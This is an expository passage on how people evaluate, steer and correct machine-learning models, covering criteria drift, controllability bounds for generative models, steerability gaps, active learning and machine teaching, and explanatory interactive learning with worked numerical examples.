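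When asked whether the finished checks agreed with their grades, participants gave a median answer of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, with answers ranging from 1 to 6.

A separate test without participants compared EvalGen with SPADE, an automatic system that chooses the criteria itself. On 100 product descriptions, of which 49 were bad, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On 84 medical summaries, both caught a third of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. The product result suggests that human choice of criteria helps, but the researchers graded the outputs themselves and also chose EvalGen's criteria, which gave it an advantage. Both systems' checks were also poor measures of quality, and a shop that relied on checks like these would often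 reject good replies.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before grading, and they doubt that more time would have settled the criteria. The study is too small and short to support such a strong claim. The participants were volunteers recruited through Twitter, most worked on a task that wasn't their own, and only three began a second round with the tool. Someone who had graded the same kind of output for a year might have stable criteria. The study does establish that experienced people revise their criteria within minutes of seeing real outputs, so a shop should grade a few dozen replies before it treats its target as settled.

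### Telling learning from drift

Shankar and colleagues call every change of criteria "drift", but some changes are improvements. Suppose the staff see a reply about a damaged battery that is 20 words over the limit because it includes a safety warning, and they exempt such warnings from the word count. They have learned something about what customers need. Suppose instead that the assistant keeps writing 110 words and the tired staff raise the kettle limit from 90 to 120. They have moved the target to fit what the model already does. A good test is whether they would have made the same change if the assistant had already been meeting the old target. They would still have exempted the safety warnings, but they probably wouldn't have raised the limit.

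People quickly forget why they changed the wording, so the staff should keep a log of the date, the old and new wording, the reply that prompted the change and the reason for it. After each entry, the staff regrade a sample of earlier replies under the new wording. A change suggests learning if the reason concerns the customer and the staff apply the new wording to old and new replies alike. It suggests drift if the only reason is what the assistant tends to produce, or if the staff apply the new wording only to new replies.

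The log also prevents a changed criterion from passing for a better model. Suppose the staff score 100 replies from the assistant before and after a round of corrections, under both versions of the limit:

| | Replies that pass at 90 words | Replies that pass at 120 words |
|---|---|---|
| Before the corrections | 60 | 78 |
| After the corrections | 66 | 88 |

The score rose from 60 to 88, but with the limit held fixed, the corrections account for only 6 or 10 points of that rise. The staff can work this out only if the old wording stays in the log.

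A log records only the changes that people notice. To find the others, the staff can mix some old replies in with the new ones and hide the earlier grades. If the wording hasn't changed but someone now grades 10 out of 50 differently, that person's standard has either changed without being logged or was never firm. The four-week experiment did this with web pages, and its result suggests that 9 or 10 changed grades out of 50 would not be unusual.

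### What a model can reach

A clear and stable target may still be one that the available corrections can't achieve. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a paper led by researchers at Apple, offer a way to test this before anyone spends weeks trying. They describe a dialogue with a generative model as a control system with four parts. The *state* is first the opening of the conversation and then whatever the model last produced. The *control input* is anything the user can vary, which in their experiments is the prompt. The *dynamics* are the model itself, which turns the conversation so far into the next output. The *readout* turns that output into a measurement. In symbols, with x for states, u for inputs and y for measurements,

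x(t) = φ(x(t−1), …, x(0); u(t−1), …, u(0)) and y(t) = h(x(t))

For the support assistant, the state might be a customer's question about a kettle, the input an instruction such as "answer in under 90 words", and the readout a word counter.

A measurement is *reachable* from a given opening if some sequence of inputs produces it. The model is *controllable* on a set of measurements if it can reach all of them from every opening. If an instruction shortens replies about kettles but has no effect when the customer begins with a long complaint, it makes short replies reachable only from the kettle opening. Because requiring every opening is strict, Cheng and colleagues also define a partial version that requires only a share 1 − α of openings. In their example, three of four openings can reach sentence lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 8 words, so the model is partially controllable on those lengths with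 α = 0.25.

Nobody can try every prompt, so the method draws prompts at random and records which measurements come up. It first divides the range of measurements into N bins. The staff might sort replies of up to 200 words into ten bins of 20 words each. They then choose a probability p and ignore any bin that a random prompt hits less often than that. A prompt misses one of the remaining bins with a probability of at most 1 − p, so *m* independent prompts all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of the N bins is therefore no more than N(1 − p)^m. To keep this chance below δ, the number of prompts must satisfy

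m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

The N inside the maximum is there because *m* prompts can't hit more than *m* bins. With N = 10, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, the second term is log(0.005) / log(0.95), or 103.3, so the staff need 104 prompts. Having 100 bins instead of 10 raises this only to 149. Looking for bins that one prompt in a hundred hits, instead of one in twenty, raises it to 528. (A worked example in the paper's appendix, with 8 bins and p = 0.001, asks for 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073.)

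The bound makes no assumptions about how the model works, so it tends to overestimate how many samples are needed. Cheng and colleagues checked it on Gemma3-4B, a small language model from Google, by treating 10,000 responses as the ground truth and repeating the procedure 200 times. The 104 samples met the 95% guarantee, but about 40 would have been enough.

Testing controllability means repeating this test from many openings. The number of openings, *k*, must be at least log(ε δ′) / log(1 − α), where ε is the error allowed in the final set and δ′ is the part of the total risk assigned to this step. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ′ = 0.04, the minimum is 59. For 95% confidence overall, each opening then needs 214 prompts instead of 104, because all 59 estimates must be right. The total is about 12,600 dialogues, which only a program could feasibly run.

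### Results by model and task

Cheng and colleagues tested three language models with three to four billion parameters. In the main task, they prompted each model for a story with a certain percentage of formality and used a separate neural network to score the result. If the score was off, an automatic message gave the requested and actual scores and asked for another try, for up to five turns. None of the models was fully controllable without examples in the first prompt, but two were when it included five examples.

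The table shows what share of the requested range each model could reach from all the sampled openings, with five examples and five turns.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 100% | not all | 100% | 100% |
| An even or odd number | not all | 100% | not all |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | less than Gemma3-4B | less than Gemma3-4B | 80% |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

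No model did well on every task, and success on one task didn't predict success on another. The entry for Gemma3-4B on even and odd numbers comes from the appendix, but the main text describes its results on that task as strong. The examples may partly explain the poor results on word length. One of the five, "Stop redistribution!", was labelled as averaging ten letters a word but averages nine.

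Even with full coverage, corrections can also work better at some targets than at others. In one dialogue with a requested formality of 25.65%, Qwen3-4B's first attempt scored 12.27% and its second 25.24%, so a single correction removed 97% of the error, a gain of 0.97 in the control loop. In another dialogue, with a request of 96.31%, the first attempt scored 99.72% and the second 99.64%. The same kind of correction removed only 2% of the error, a gain of 0.02, and after three more the model repeated a sentence it had already written. The second dialogue still counts as a success because the experiment tolerated an error of 10 percentage points.

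Among versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones reached more of the formality range. Without examples, though, even the largest missed the requested formality by about 25 points on average, compared with 33 points for random scores. These models are small by current standards, so the figures are a poor guide to what the best models can do.

Image models were asked for 0 to 20 objects of 80 different kinds. The best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by 3.5 objects, though its counts rose and fell with the number requested. FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, could produce the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between the saturation requested and the saturation produced was below 0.1. Saturation is controllable by the paper's own definition, since every value turns up for some prompt, although the main text calls it uncontrollable. In practice, a user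 who wants a pale image can't tell which prompt will produce one.

### How to read a negative result

A test that finds a model is not controllable guarantees this only for the kind of prompt the tester sampled. In the formality task, the prompts differed only in the number they contained, and asking for "a text to your best friend" might produce a level of informality that "10% formal" doesn't. The finding depends just as much on how the output is measured. The formality scorer and the object detector make mistakes, and a word counter will count a short wrong answer as a success.

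The estimate can also exclude values that belong in the partially controllable set, although Cheng and colleagues write that it never does. It keeps a value only if every sampled opening reached it. Suppose 95% of openings can reach a value and the rest never do. With α = 0.1 the value belongs in the set, but the chance that 59 sampled openings all reach it is 0.95^59, or about 5%. Low coverage may therefore come from a few openings that cannot reach a value. This could explain why SmolLM3-3B usually produced an even or odd number as asked and still failed the test.

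The method needs many more prompts when a target combines several properties. Three properties with ten bins each make up to 1,000 bins, and if all are equally likely, p can't exceed 0.001. The bound then requires about 9,900 prompts from a single opening. Cheng and colleagues recommend coarser bins, such as "acceptable" and "not acceptable". With N = 2 and the earlier values of δ and p, the shop needs 72 varied instructions for its kettle question. If none of them yields a reply that is both brief and complete, the staff can be 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty such instructions would. They should then try another kind of correction or relax the target.

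### Outputs that users fail to reach

If a few of the 72 instructions do work, the staff still have to find instructions like them. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, measure how well people manage this. (Their title uses "reachable" for what a user can achieve in practice, which is narrower than Cheng and colleagues' meaning.) They divide a user's disappointment into two parts:

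best possible result − user's result = (best possible − model's best) + (model's best − user's result)

The first bracket is the *producibility gap* and the second is the *steerability gap*. If a perfect picture is worth 10, the model's best attempt is worth 9 and the user gets a 5, the gaps are 1 and 4. A better model could gain the user at most one point, and better ways to steer it could gain up to four.

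Vafa and colleagues measured the second gap alone by asking people to make a model reproduce an image it had already produced, so the producibility gap was zero by design. Across ten image models, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 such images, with five prompts for each. Other people judged the results unsatisfactory 60% of the time and very satisfactory only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

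The wording of the prompts was only part of the problem. Often, people said roughly what they wanted and the model produced something else. In 54% of cases, judges thought the person's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made from it.

People's best attempt improved on their first by 23% on a measure of image similarity. Anyone who keeps the best of five attempts will improve by luck, so Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each first prompt without seeing the goal or any image. With as many attempts as the people had, these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the human improvement, and with 20 attempts, 87%. The shop could likewise compare its staff's five revised instructions with five random rewordings. If the staff's revisions do no better, the staff are not yet steering the assistant.

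A smaller study with text had similar results. Sixty-two people tried to make language models turn a news headline into a given rewritten version, and judges were very satisfied with 17% of the results. The task was artificially hard because people could not use any of the new words in the goal headline. In both studies, people also had to reproduce one particular output, while most users would accept many, and the models were from 2024 or earlier. People probably fail less often today than they did in these studies, but the comparison with blind rewriting doesn't depend on the percentages.

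One way to close the steerability gap is to limit what the model can produce. When Vafa and colleagues restricted an image model to fewer random starting points, people came closer to their goals, but the model could produce fewer of the images that someone might want. Similarly, a support assistant that picks from ten fixed replies would be very easy to steer but would leave many questions unanswered.

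Changing the form of the correction avoids that trade-off. In a study with 500 people, some rewrote their prompts as before, while others wrote one prompt and then chose in each round between the current image and two variations of it. After five attempts, the final image was better than the first for 55% of those who rewrote prompts and 62% of those who chose between images. Among those who chose, the figure was 74% when the program had learned how different to make the variations. These results may overstate the method's benefit, because the program learned from simulated users who picked the image with the highest similarity score, and the study used the same score to judge the final images. But choosing did better than rewriting even without that learning. The shop's staff may likewise find it easier to pick the better of two rewritten replies than to write the instruction that would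 produce it.

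## Steering with examples and labels

Labelling examples takes less technical knowledge than any other way of correcting a model. Someone using a spam filter only has to recognise whether a given email is spam, without understanding weights or thresholds. Choosing which emails to label is the difficult part.

### One round of labelling

Suppose the filter has put a club newsletter in the junk folder. A careful round of correction has five steps:

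1. Look at a batch of recent mistakes, not just the newsletter, to see whether they have something in common.
2. Choose the next email to label, or accept one that the program proposes.
3. Label it by the current definition of spam, and record the date.
4. Retrain the filter on all the labels so far, including the old ones.
5. Check the newsletter again, then its neighbours, meaning emails that resemble it or share its features.

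Users tend to skip the fifth step because the newsletter is now in the inbox and the problem looks solved. The second step most affects how many labels the job takes.

### A cut-off at 0.37

Suppose a learner must find a cut-off on a line from 0 to 1 to within 0.01, and the true cut-off is 0.37. The learner always estimates the cut-off as the midpoint between the highest point labelled "below" and the lowest point labelled "above". Once those two points are 0.02 or less apart, the estimate is guaranteed to be close enough.

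If *n* points are chosen at random and labelled, the average gap is about 2/*n*. An average gap of 0.02 therefore requires about 100 labels, and being 95% sure that the gap is no larger than 0.02 requires about 240.

In active learning, the learner can query the midpoint of the gap, starting with 0.5, then 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on. Each label halves the gap. Six labels leave a gap of 0.016, which is enough, and a seventh brings it below 0.01. A teacher who knows the answer needs only two examples, 0.365 labelled "below" and 0.375 labelled "above".

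| Who chooses the points | Labels needed to get within 0.01 | Within 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| The learner, by halving | 6 | 9 |
| A teacher who knows the cut-off | 2 | 2 |

Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, describes how error generally falls with the number of labelled examples, n. It shrinks roughly as 1/n when the examples are chosen at random and as 1/2ⁿ when the learner chooses them (active learning). A teacher needs only two examples to reach any precision. The *teaching dimension* of a family of rules is the number of well-chosen examples needed to teach its hardest rule.

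These figures assume that every label is correct. If the person wrongly says that 0.5 is "below", the halving learner never tests values below 0.5 again, so the cut-off ends up just above 0.5 even if every later answer is right. If people get one answer in 20 wrong, 26% of six-question sessions contain at least one mistake. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces this to 4% but requires 18 labels. One wrong label does less harm among a hundred random ones, because it hardly moves the cut-off if the learner picks the one that contradicts the fewest labels.

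The two-example lesson also depends on how the learner works. A filter that takes a small training step for each label, like the one in the earlier newsletter example, would barely change after two labels. A teacher who knows the cut-off is 0.37 could also type it in directly. Teaching by example is more useful when people can recognise borderline cases but can't write down the rule that separates them.

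### How people choose examples

In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked people to teach a robot a cut-off on a line and found three strategies. According to the summary in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014), most people started at the two extremes and alternated between the classes, some moved steadily from one end to the other, and some showed only positive examples. Nobody started with the two points next to the boundary.

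Starting at the extremes can waste labels on the learner described above, though it is a sensible way to teach a person. Suppose someone labels 0 and 1, then 0.1 and 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.3 and 0.7. After eight correct labels, the learner's cut-off is still at 0.5, where the first pair put it. Khan and colleagues suggest that people start at the extremes because they think of examples as differing in many ways, not just in their position on one line. Going from easy examples to hard ones works well for some other learners.

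Cakmak and Thomaz tested whether instruction helps people teach by asking 160 paid online workers to train a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one. In one version, the faces had 16 features with two possible values each, and only the brows and the mouth decided whether a face was angry. The robot kept every rule that fitted the examples so far and answered "Not sure" unless all those rules agreed.

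The best way to teach "angry" takes four examples. The teacher starts with an angry face, then gives a second angry face with all 14 irrelevant features reversed, which shows that none of them matters. The teacher then changes only the brows in one example and only the mouth in another. Neither face is angry, so both features matter. With *r* relevant features out of *n*, this method takes *r* + 2 examples, or *n* + 1 if every feature is relevant.

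Half of the participants received these steps as instructions, and the rest were told only to teach well with few examples.

| | No instruction | Step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the exact rule | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Did so with the fewest possible examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Robot's average accuracy after that number of examples | 39% | 82% |

The 39% is less bad than it sounds, because this robot said "Not sure" instead of giving wrong answers. Uninstructed teachers often changed one irrelevant feature at a time. That would help a human pupil who can't keep track of many changes, but it takes 14 examples to teach what a single example could.

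Even with instructions, only 17 of the 80 people followed the steps perfectly, but 57 reported no problems, so many didn't notice their mistakes. They found it hard to remember the original face and which features they had already changed. An interface that stores earlier examples would help. So would sharing the work between the person and the robot, which Cakmak and Thomaz propose more generally in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*. For the angry face, the person could show the two positive examples and the robot could then ask about the brows and the mouth. That still takes four examples, whereas a robot that started from one angry face and asked about each feature in turn would need 17.

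For many learners, nobody knows the best sequence of examples, so Cakmak and Thomaz also tested a simpler hint: vary the positive examples widely and make the negative ones near misses. In three further experiments with 40 people each, the hint improved teaching, though for faces it helped less than the full steps. In one of them, people chose pictures to teach a classifier to tell polar bears from other animals. Those with the hint picked more animals in snow, and their classifier was significantly more accurate after five examples. The advantage disappeared by the end because there were only 50 pictures and everyone could label plenty of them. Because people judge what is borderline by the features they see themselves, some chose a panda as a near miss, although the classifier used only colours and the panda picture was not close to the boundary.

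The participants in all four experiments knew the target rule in advance, and the face interface highlighted the relevant features. Someone who is still working out what they want would probably teach less well. The hint also leads people to the cases they label least consistently, such as pages about lions for someone sorting web pages about cats. A teacher who can't reliably tell 0.365 from 0.375 would do better with 0.33 and 0.41, which give the same cut-off, 0.37.

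### When the learner asks the questions

Active learning saves people from having to choose examples, but it can make teaching unpleasant. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon about pairs of paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle on top of a square. There were 552 possible pairs, and the robot, much like the halving learner, asked about a pair on which the remaining rules disagreed most.

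Each person taught the robot under four conditions: the robot asked no questions, asked after every example, asked only when the person's examples were becoming uninformative, or asked only when the person invited a question. Without questions, 6 of the 24 people taught the rule exactly. All three kinds of questioning led to more accurate rules from fewer examples, with no significant difference between them.

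Some people found the constant questions effortless, and one said it was easy "because I didn't have to think". Others felt bombarded or pushed aside. Amershi and colleagues describe the stream of questions as annoying and report that some participants lost track of what they were teaching. On average, though, people enjoyed constant questions more than none. Of the two more restrained modes, two-thirds of people preferred the one in which they invited the questions themselves.

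The robot's questions also affected when people stopped teaching. People overestimated what the robot had learned if it asked no questions, which leads them to stop too early. When it did ask, they underestimated what it had learned and kept teaching after it had the exact rule, so the sessions were not significantly shorter. The robot might have saved that time by reporting how many rules still fitted the examples.

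People also ignored some questions. The robot could ask them to swap only one shape at a time, so it sometimes had to ask about a pair it could already classify to reach a useful one. Some people tested the robot on such a pair, found that it classified it correctly, and lost confidence in its questions.

The study probably overstates how much the questions helped. Everyone taught without questions first, so they had more practice by the time the robot began asking. Each mode also had a different rule to teach, which makes any two modes harder to compare. The comparison among the three questioning modes is more reliable because their order varied.

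### Musicians and the Wekinator

Labelling can change the person training the model as well as the model itself. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman developed the Wekinator, a program for making musical instruments controlled by gestures. The user records pairs of gestures and sounds, such as a raised arm and a high note. A neural network learns to produce sounds for the positions in between, and the user tests the instrument by playing it.

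Amershi and colleagues report that students who used the program in a course on music and computing learned to recognise noise in their training examples and to record clearer ones. A professional cellist who was training a program to recognise her gestures discovered from the model's errors that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. This had made her examples inconsistent, and the best way to correct them was to change how she played.

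Some students also changed their goals to fit what the model could do. By the earlier test, this looks like drift rather than learning, since they would have had no reason to change if the model had already done what they wanted. This may not matter for a new instrument, because the player can settle for any sound they like, but it would be dangerous in someone training a model to detect tumours. The Wekinator evidence comes from observation, without a comparison group or a count of how many students changed their goals.

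### How labelling goes wrong

**Inconsistent labels.** If someone labels a value of 0.36 "above" and 0.38 "below", no cut-off can satisfy both. Conflicts like this show up as training error that stops falling and changes little as labels are added. The user can find them by listing pairs of very similar examples with opposite labels. Relabelling a few of these without seeing the earlier answers helps distinguish slips from real uncertainty. The user can correct slips and move on, but if they keep changing their mind, they need to settle the definition first.

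**A lopsided sample.** Suppose 20% of a user's mail is spam, but half of the labelled emails are. The odds of spam are 1 to 4 in the real mail and 1 to 1 in the training data. If the labelled emails are otherwise typical, the filter will overstate every email's odds of being spam by a factor of four, so an email with a true spam probability of 50% gets 80%. Too much mail of every kind will end up in the junk folder. The spam filter adds weighted features to a starting number, so subtracting ln 4, or about 1.39, from that number corrects the error.

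Active learning and near-miss teaching deliberately favour hard cases, so a filter's error rate on those examples is a poor guide to its error rate on ordinary mail. The held-out test set has to be a random sample of ordinary mail.

Training a model to fix one case can break others. In the earlier example, one training step on a stranger's newsletter, which had the word "prize" and two links, lowered its spam probability from 88% to 81%. If the user repeats the step until the newsletter falls below the filter's 50% threshold, it takes five steps in all and the probability ends at 46%. But those steps also change the weight on links from 0.5 to −0.22, so the filter now treats links as a sign of wanted mail. The spam probability of a stranger's email with six links and no "prize" falls from 88% to 6%.

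Retraining on all the labels limits this damage, since the old spam examples raise the weight again. Users can detect the damage by counting both the errors each round corrects and the new ones it introduces. If a round corrects 6 errors in 200 emails and introduces 9, the error rate rises by only 1.5 percentage points, which is easy to miss. But if all nine newly misclassified emails contain many links, the user knows what went wrong.

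Labels can't help the filter separate two emails that have the same features. If a scam, like the newsletter, comes from a stranger, mentions a prize and has two links, the filter must give both emails the same score. When the user corrects the filter on one, it will get the other wrong. To tell them apart, the filter needs a new feature, such as whether the user has subscribed to the sender.

**Old labels for a new target.** Suppose the person teaching the cut-off decides that it should be 0.45 instead of 0.37. Out of 100 random old labels, about eight lie between the two values and are now wrong. A learner that minimises contradictions will stay near 0.37 until new labels in that range outnumber the old ones. Only 8% of random points fall there, so this takes about another 100 labels. Relabelling the eight old points would fix the problem immediately. The user can recognise the problem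 when the model's predictions match the older labels but keep contradicting the newest ones, but only if each label has a date.

### Teaching with more than labels

A label gives the right answer for one case but not the reason for it, and people can often supply more. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz distinguish three kinds of question a robot can ask. It can ask for a label ("Is this a correct way to pour?"), for a demonstration ("How would you pour from here?") or about a feature ("Does the height of the cup matter?"). In the face experiment, two answers about features would have shown that the brows and mouth matter.

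In *An Interactive Human-Machine Learning Interface for Collecting and Learning from Complex Annotations*, Erskine, Clifford and colleagues (2024) let a person draw an arrow from an example in the direction that would change its label. Training then penalises the model if the probability of the current label doesn't fall along the arrow. On the line from 0 to 1, someone could label 0.2 "below" and draw an arrow to the right, which gives the direction of the cut-off but not its distance. The researchers demonstrated this on artificial two-dimensional data, where people can easily see the right direction, and did not test it with users.

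*Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that people teach by acting and talking. Twenty competitive soccer players wore a mixed-reality headset, which adds virtual objects to the wearer's view. Each explained a tactic aloud, such as how to lure a defender away from a teammate, while acting it out twice among virtual players. A model that processes both images and text turned the recordings into a program. The system then showed the player a diagram of the program's decisions and a narrated replay. The player could correct each once by speaking and marking places, and most players gave one correction.

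Kim and colleagues measured *correctness*, the player's score for the replay on a fixed checklist, and *completeness*, the share of the player's own sketch of the tactic that appeared in the program's diagram. Before any correction, correctness averaged 70% and completeness 77%, with large differences between players. Corrections raised completeness by an average of 16.7 percentage points (p = 0.03) and correctness by 6.9 points (p = 0.10).

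These results are encouraging but weak. The gain in completeness is an average over 12 players, and if the other eight didn't change, the average over all 20 would be about 10 points. The tests were only for improvement, and testing for change in either direction would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.06 and 0.20. The players also scored their own programs. No comparison group of players used demonstration or speech alone to teach, so the study can't show that combining the two caused the improvement.

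How people explained the tactic seemed to affect how well their programs scored. Of the ten players whose first programs scored above 80%, nine had stated the purpose of their actions and seven had described more than one possible outcome, such as shooting if the way was clear and passing if it wasn't. Seven of the other ten had left out either the purpose or the alternative outcomes. A system could prompt for both by asking "Why?" and "What if that doesn't work?"

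Seven of the 20 players saw no improvement on either measure after their corrections. In four cases, the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system didn't show which one. In two others, a correction removed parts of the tactic that the player wanted to keep. One player finished with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model treated this as part of the tactic and cut the program short. To save time, the researchers had left the original recordings out of the model's input when players corrected the replay. Including them would have made the model more likely to keep the earlier parts, much as retraining a spam filter on all the old labels helps it keep what it learned before the latest correction.

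## Correcting the reasons behind predictions

More labels don't always help, because two models can agree on every labelled example and still disagree about new ones. Suppose that in a user's training emails, the word "prize" and an "unsubscribe" link always occur together. The spam filter's score is

score = −1.5 + w₁ × (prize) + w₂ × (unsubscribe link)

and training finds that emails with both features should score 1.5, an 82% probability of spam. This requires w₁ + w₂ = 3, but any two weights with that sum fit the labels equally well. They give different answers for a club newsletter that has the link but doesn't mention a prize.

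| w₁ (prize) | w₂ (link) | Spam probability, email with both | Spam probability, newsletter with only the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 82% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 82% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 82% | 82% |

Labelling more of the same mail can't show which filter is right, and all three would have the same error rate on a held-out test of that mail. Many training programs add a small penalty on the squares of all the weights, which favours the even split because 1.5² + 1.5² is less than 3² + 0². A user who knows that unsubscribe links are harmless can penalise w₂ alone. Training then moves all the weight to "prize", which removes the penalty without changing any prediction on the training emails, and the newsletter's spam probability falls from 50% to 18%.

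In *explanatory interactive learning*, the user corrects the model's reasons as well as its answers. The system has to show which features drove a prediction and turn the user's objection into a change to the model.

### Editing the words in a text classifier

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, describe a program called EluciDebug that does both in one display. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. Its classifier, of a type called naive Bayes, works out how probable each folder is from the words in the message:

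Pr(folder | message) ∝ Pr(folder) × ∏ Pr(word | folder)^(number of times the word occurs in the message)

Pr(folder) is the folder's share of the labelled messages. The probability of a word in a folder is

Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

where F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages, and p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, usually 1. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. Without the extra occurrences, a single word that had never appeared in a folder would reduce that folder's probability to zero.

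For each message, EluciDebug shows the words the classifier used, with stronger evidence in larger type and each word in the colour of the folder it favours. Bars beside the words show the sizes of the folders. Another display lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each folder. The user can add words, remove them or drag a bar. Dragging a bar up raises the word's probability in that folder.

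Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur a combined 40 times in each folder, and the folders are the same size. "Stanley" occurs three times under hockey and never under baseball, so its probabilities are 4/50 and 1/50. A message in which "Stanley" is the only known word is 80% likely to be about hockey. If the user drags the hockey bar until p is 5, the word's probability under hockey becomes 8/54, and the message is 88% likely to be about hockey. The larger denominator also makes every other word slightly less probable under hockey. If "player" occurs equally often in both folders, a message in which it is the only known word goes from 50% to 52% likely to be about baseball.

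As the user labels more messages, F grows and a fixed p would have less and less effect. EluciDebug therefore raises p in proportion, so that new labels don't gradually cancel the user's edit. It also offers unlimited undo and marks each prediction that the last edit changed.

To test the program, Kulesza and colleagues asked 77 people with little or no programming experience to sort hockey and baseball messages for 30 minutes. The classifier started with ten labelled messages, ten words and another 1,185 unlabelled messages. Forty people used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of messages filed under a topic that belong there and the share of the topic's messages that the classifier found.

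| | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the words in use during the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The first F1 comparison is somewhat unfair to the people who only labelled. Their classifier could use just ten words at a time, a limit that keeps explanations readable but is unnecessary without them. When Kulesza and colleagues removed the limit after the session, the people who only labelled scored higher. But this analysis ignored the word edits, so it mainly compares 182 labels with 47. Kulesza and colleagues never tested the word edits with the full vocabulary, a combination that might have worked best.

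After the same number of actions, the EluciDebug users' classifiers were at least as good under either vocabulary. Editing words therefore makes sense when there are few labels, as with a new folder that has received three emails. Someone who can label six messages a minute, as these people did, may do better to keep labelling.

The EluciDebug users also scored 52% higher on a test of how well they understood the classifier. Some of this gain may come from a chart of the important words, which they could see during the test and the other group could not.

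### Turning a correction into new examples

Dragging bars works because naive Bayes has a separate number for each word in each folder. A neural network has no such number to edit. CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced, avoids the problem by turning the user's correction into training examples. One round goes as follows:

1. The program selects an unlabelled example, as in active learning, and shows the user the model's prediction and an explanation.
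2. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label.
3. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts that should not have mattered.
4. For each marked part, the program makes *c* copies of the example in which that part is random or replaced, and gives them the same label as the original.
5. The program retrains the model on all the examples, including the copies.

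In the spam example, the user marks the unsubscribe link as irrelevant, and CAIPI adds a copy of the email without the link, labelled spam. The original training data had no such email. If the copy must also score 1.5, then −1.5 + w₁ = 1.5, so w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 0.

Teso and Kersting tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, after adding a small grey patch to a corner of each picture. The patch's shade matched the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained on these pictures classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one copy of each training picture with a randomly shaded patch raised this to 82%, and adding three copies raised it to 85%. Accuracy on the training pictures fell from 98% to 92%, as expected when a network relies less on the patch.

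These corrections came from a program that knew where every patch was and corrected every training picture. A person would correct a few dozen and miss some. The result shows that the copies work if the corrections are complete, but not how many corrections a person would need to make.

A test with small coloured images came closer to the problem of w₁ + w₂ = 3. Two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row, fitted every label, and the corrections favoured one rule or the other. The corrections had little effect on a classifier that tends to spread its weights over many features, but a clear effect on one that tends to use few. So a correction may fail because nothing in training pushes the model to drop the unwanted feature, even after the user has marked it.

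CAIPI also depends on the explanation being accurate. Teso and Kersting used LIME, a program that removes random parts of an example, such as words, and records how the prediction changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results and reports the parts with the largest weights. Because the removals are random, two runs of LIME can produce different explanations for the same prediction, so they ran it ten times and kept the parts it reported most often.

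LIME can also miss what a model relies on. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, joined measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours, so that a network could use either to predict the class. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the network had been using them. But in their example, the only feature LIME identified as important was a tumour measurement. Someone who saw this explanation would have found nothing to correct. A direct check is to change the suspected feature and see whether the prediction changes.

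Explanations affect how much people trust a model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three training sessions with identical predictions. The predictions were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. When the session had no explanations, 6 students believed the model had learned the correct rule. When the explanations eventually highlighted the right pixels, 11 did, and when they never did, 2 did. The students made no corrections themselves, so the study doesn't show whether they could have fixed the model.

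### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues put the correction into the loss instead of the data. Their explanation is the *input gradient*, the rate at which the model's output changes when one input feature changes slightly. The user marks features that should not matter, and training penalises large gradients on them. The full loss is

L = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

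The first part is the usual loss for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gave that class. In the middle part, Aₙ_d is 1 if the user has marked feature *d* as irrelevant for example *n*, and 0 otherwise. The last part is the usual penalty on large parameters θ. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ weight the penalties.

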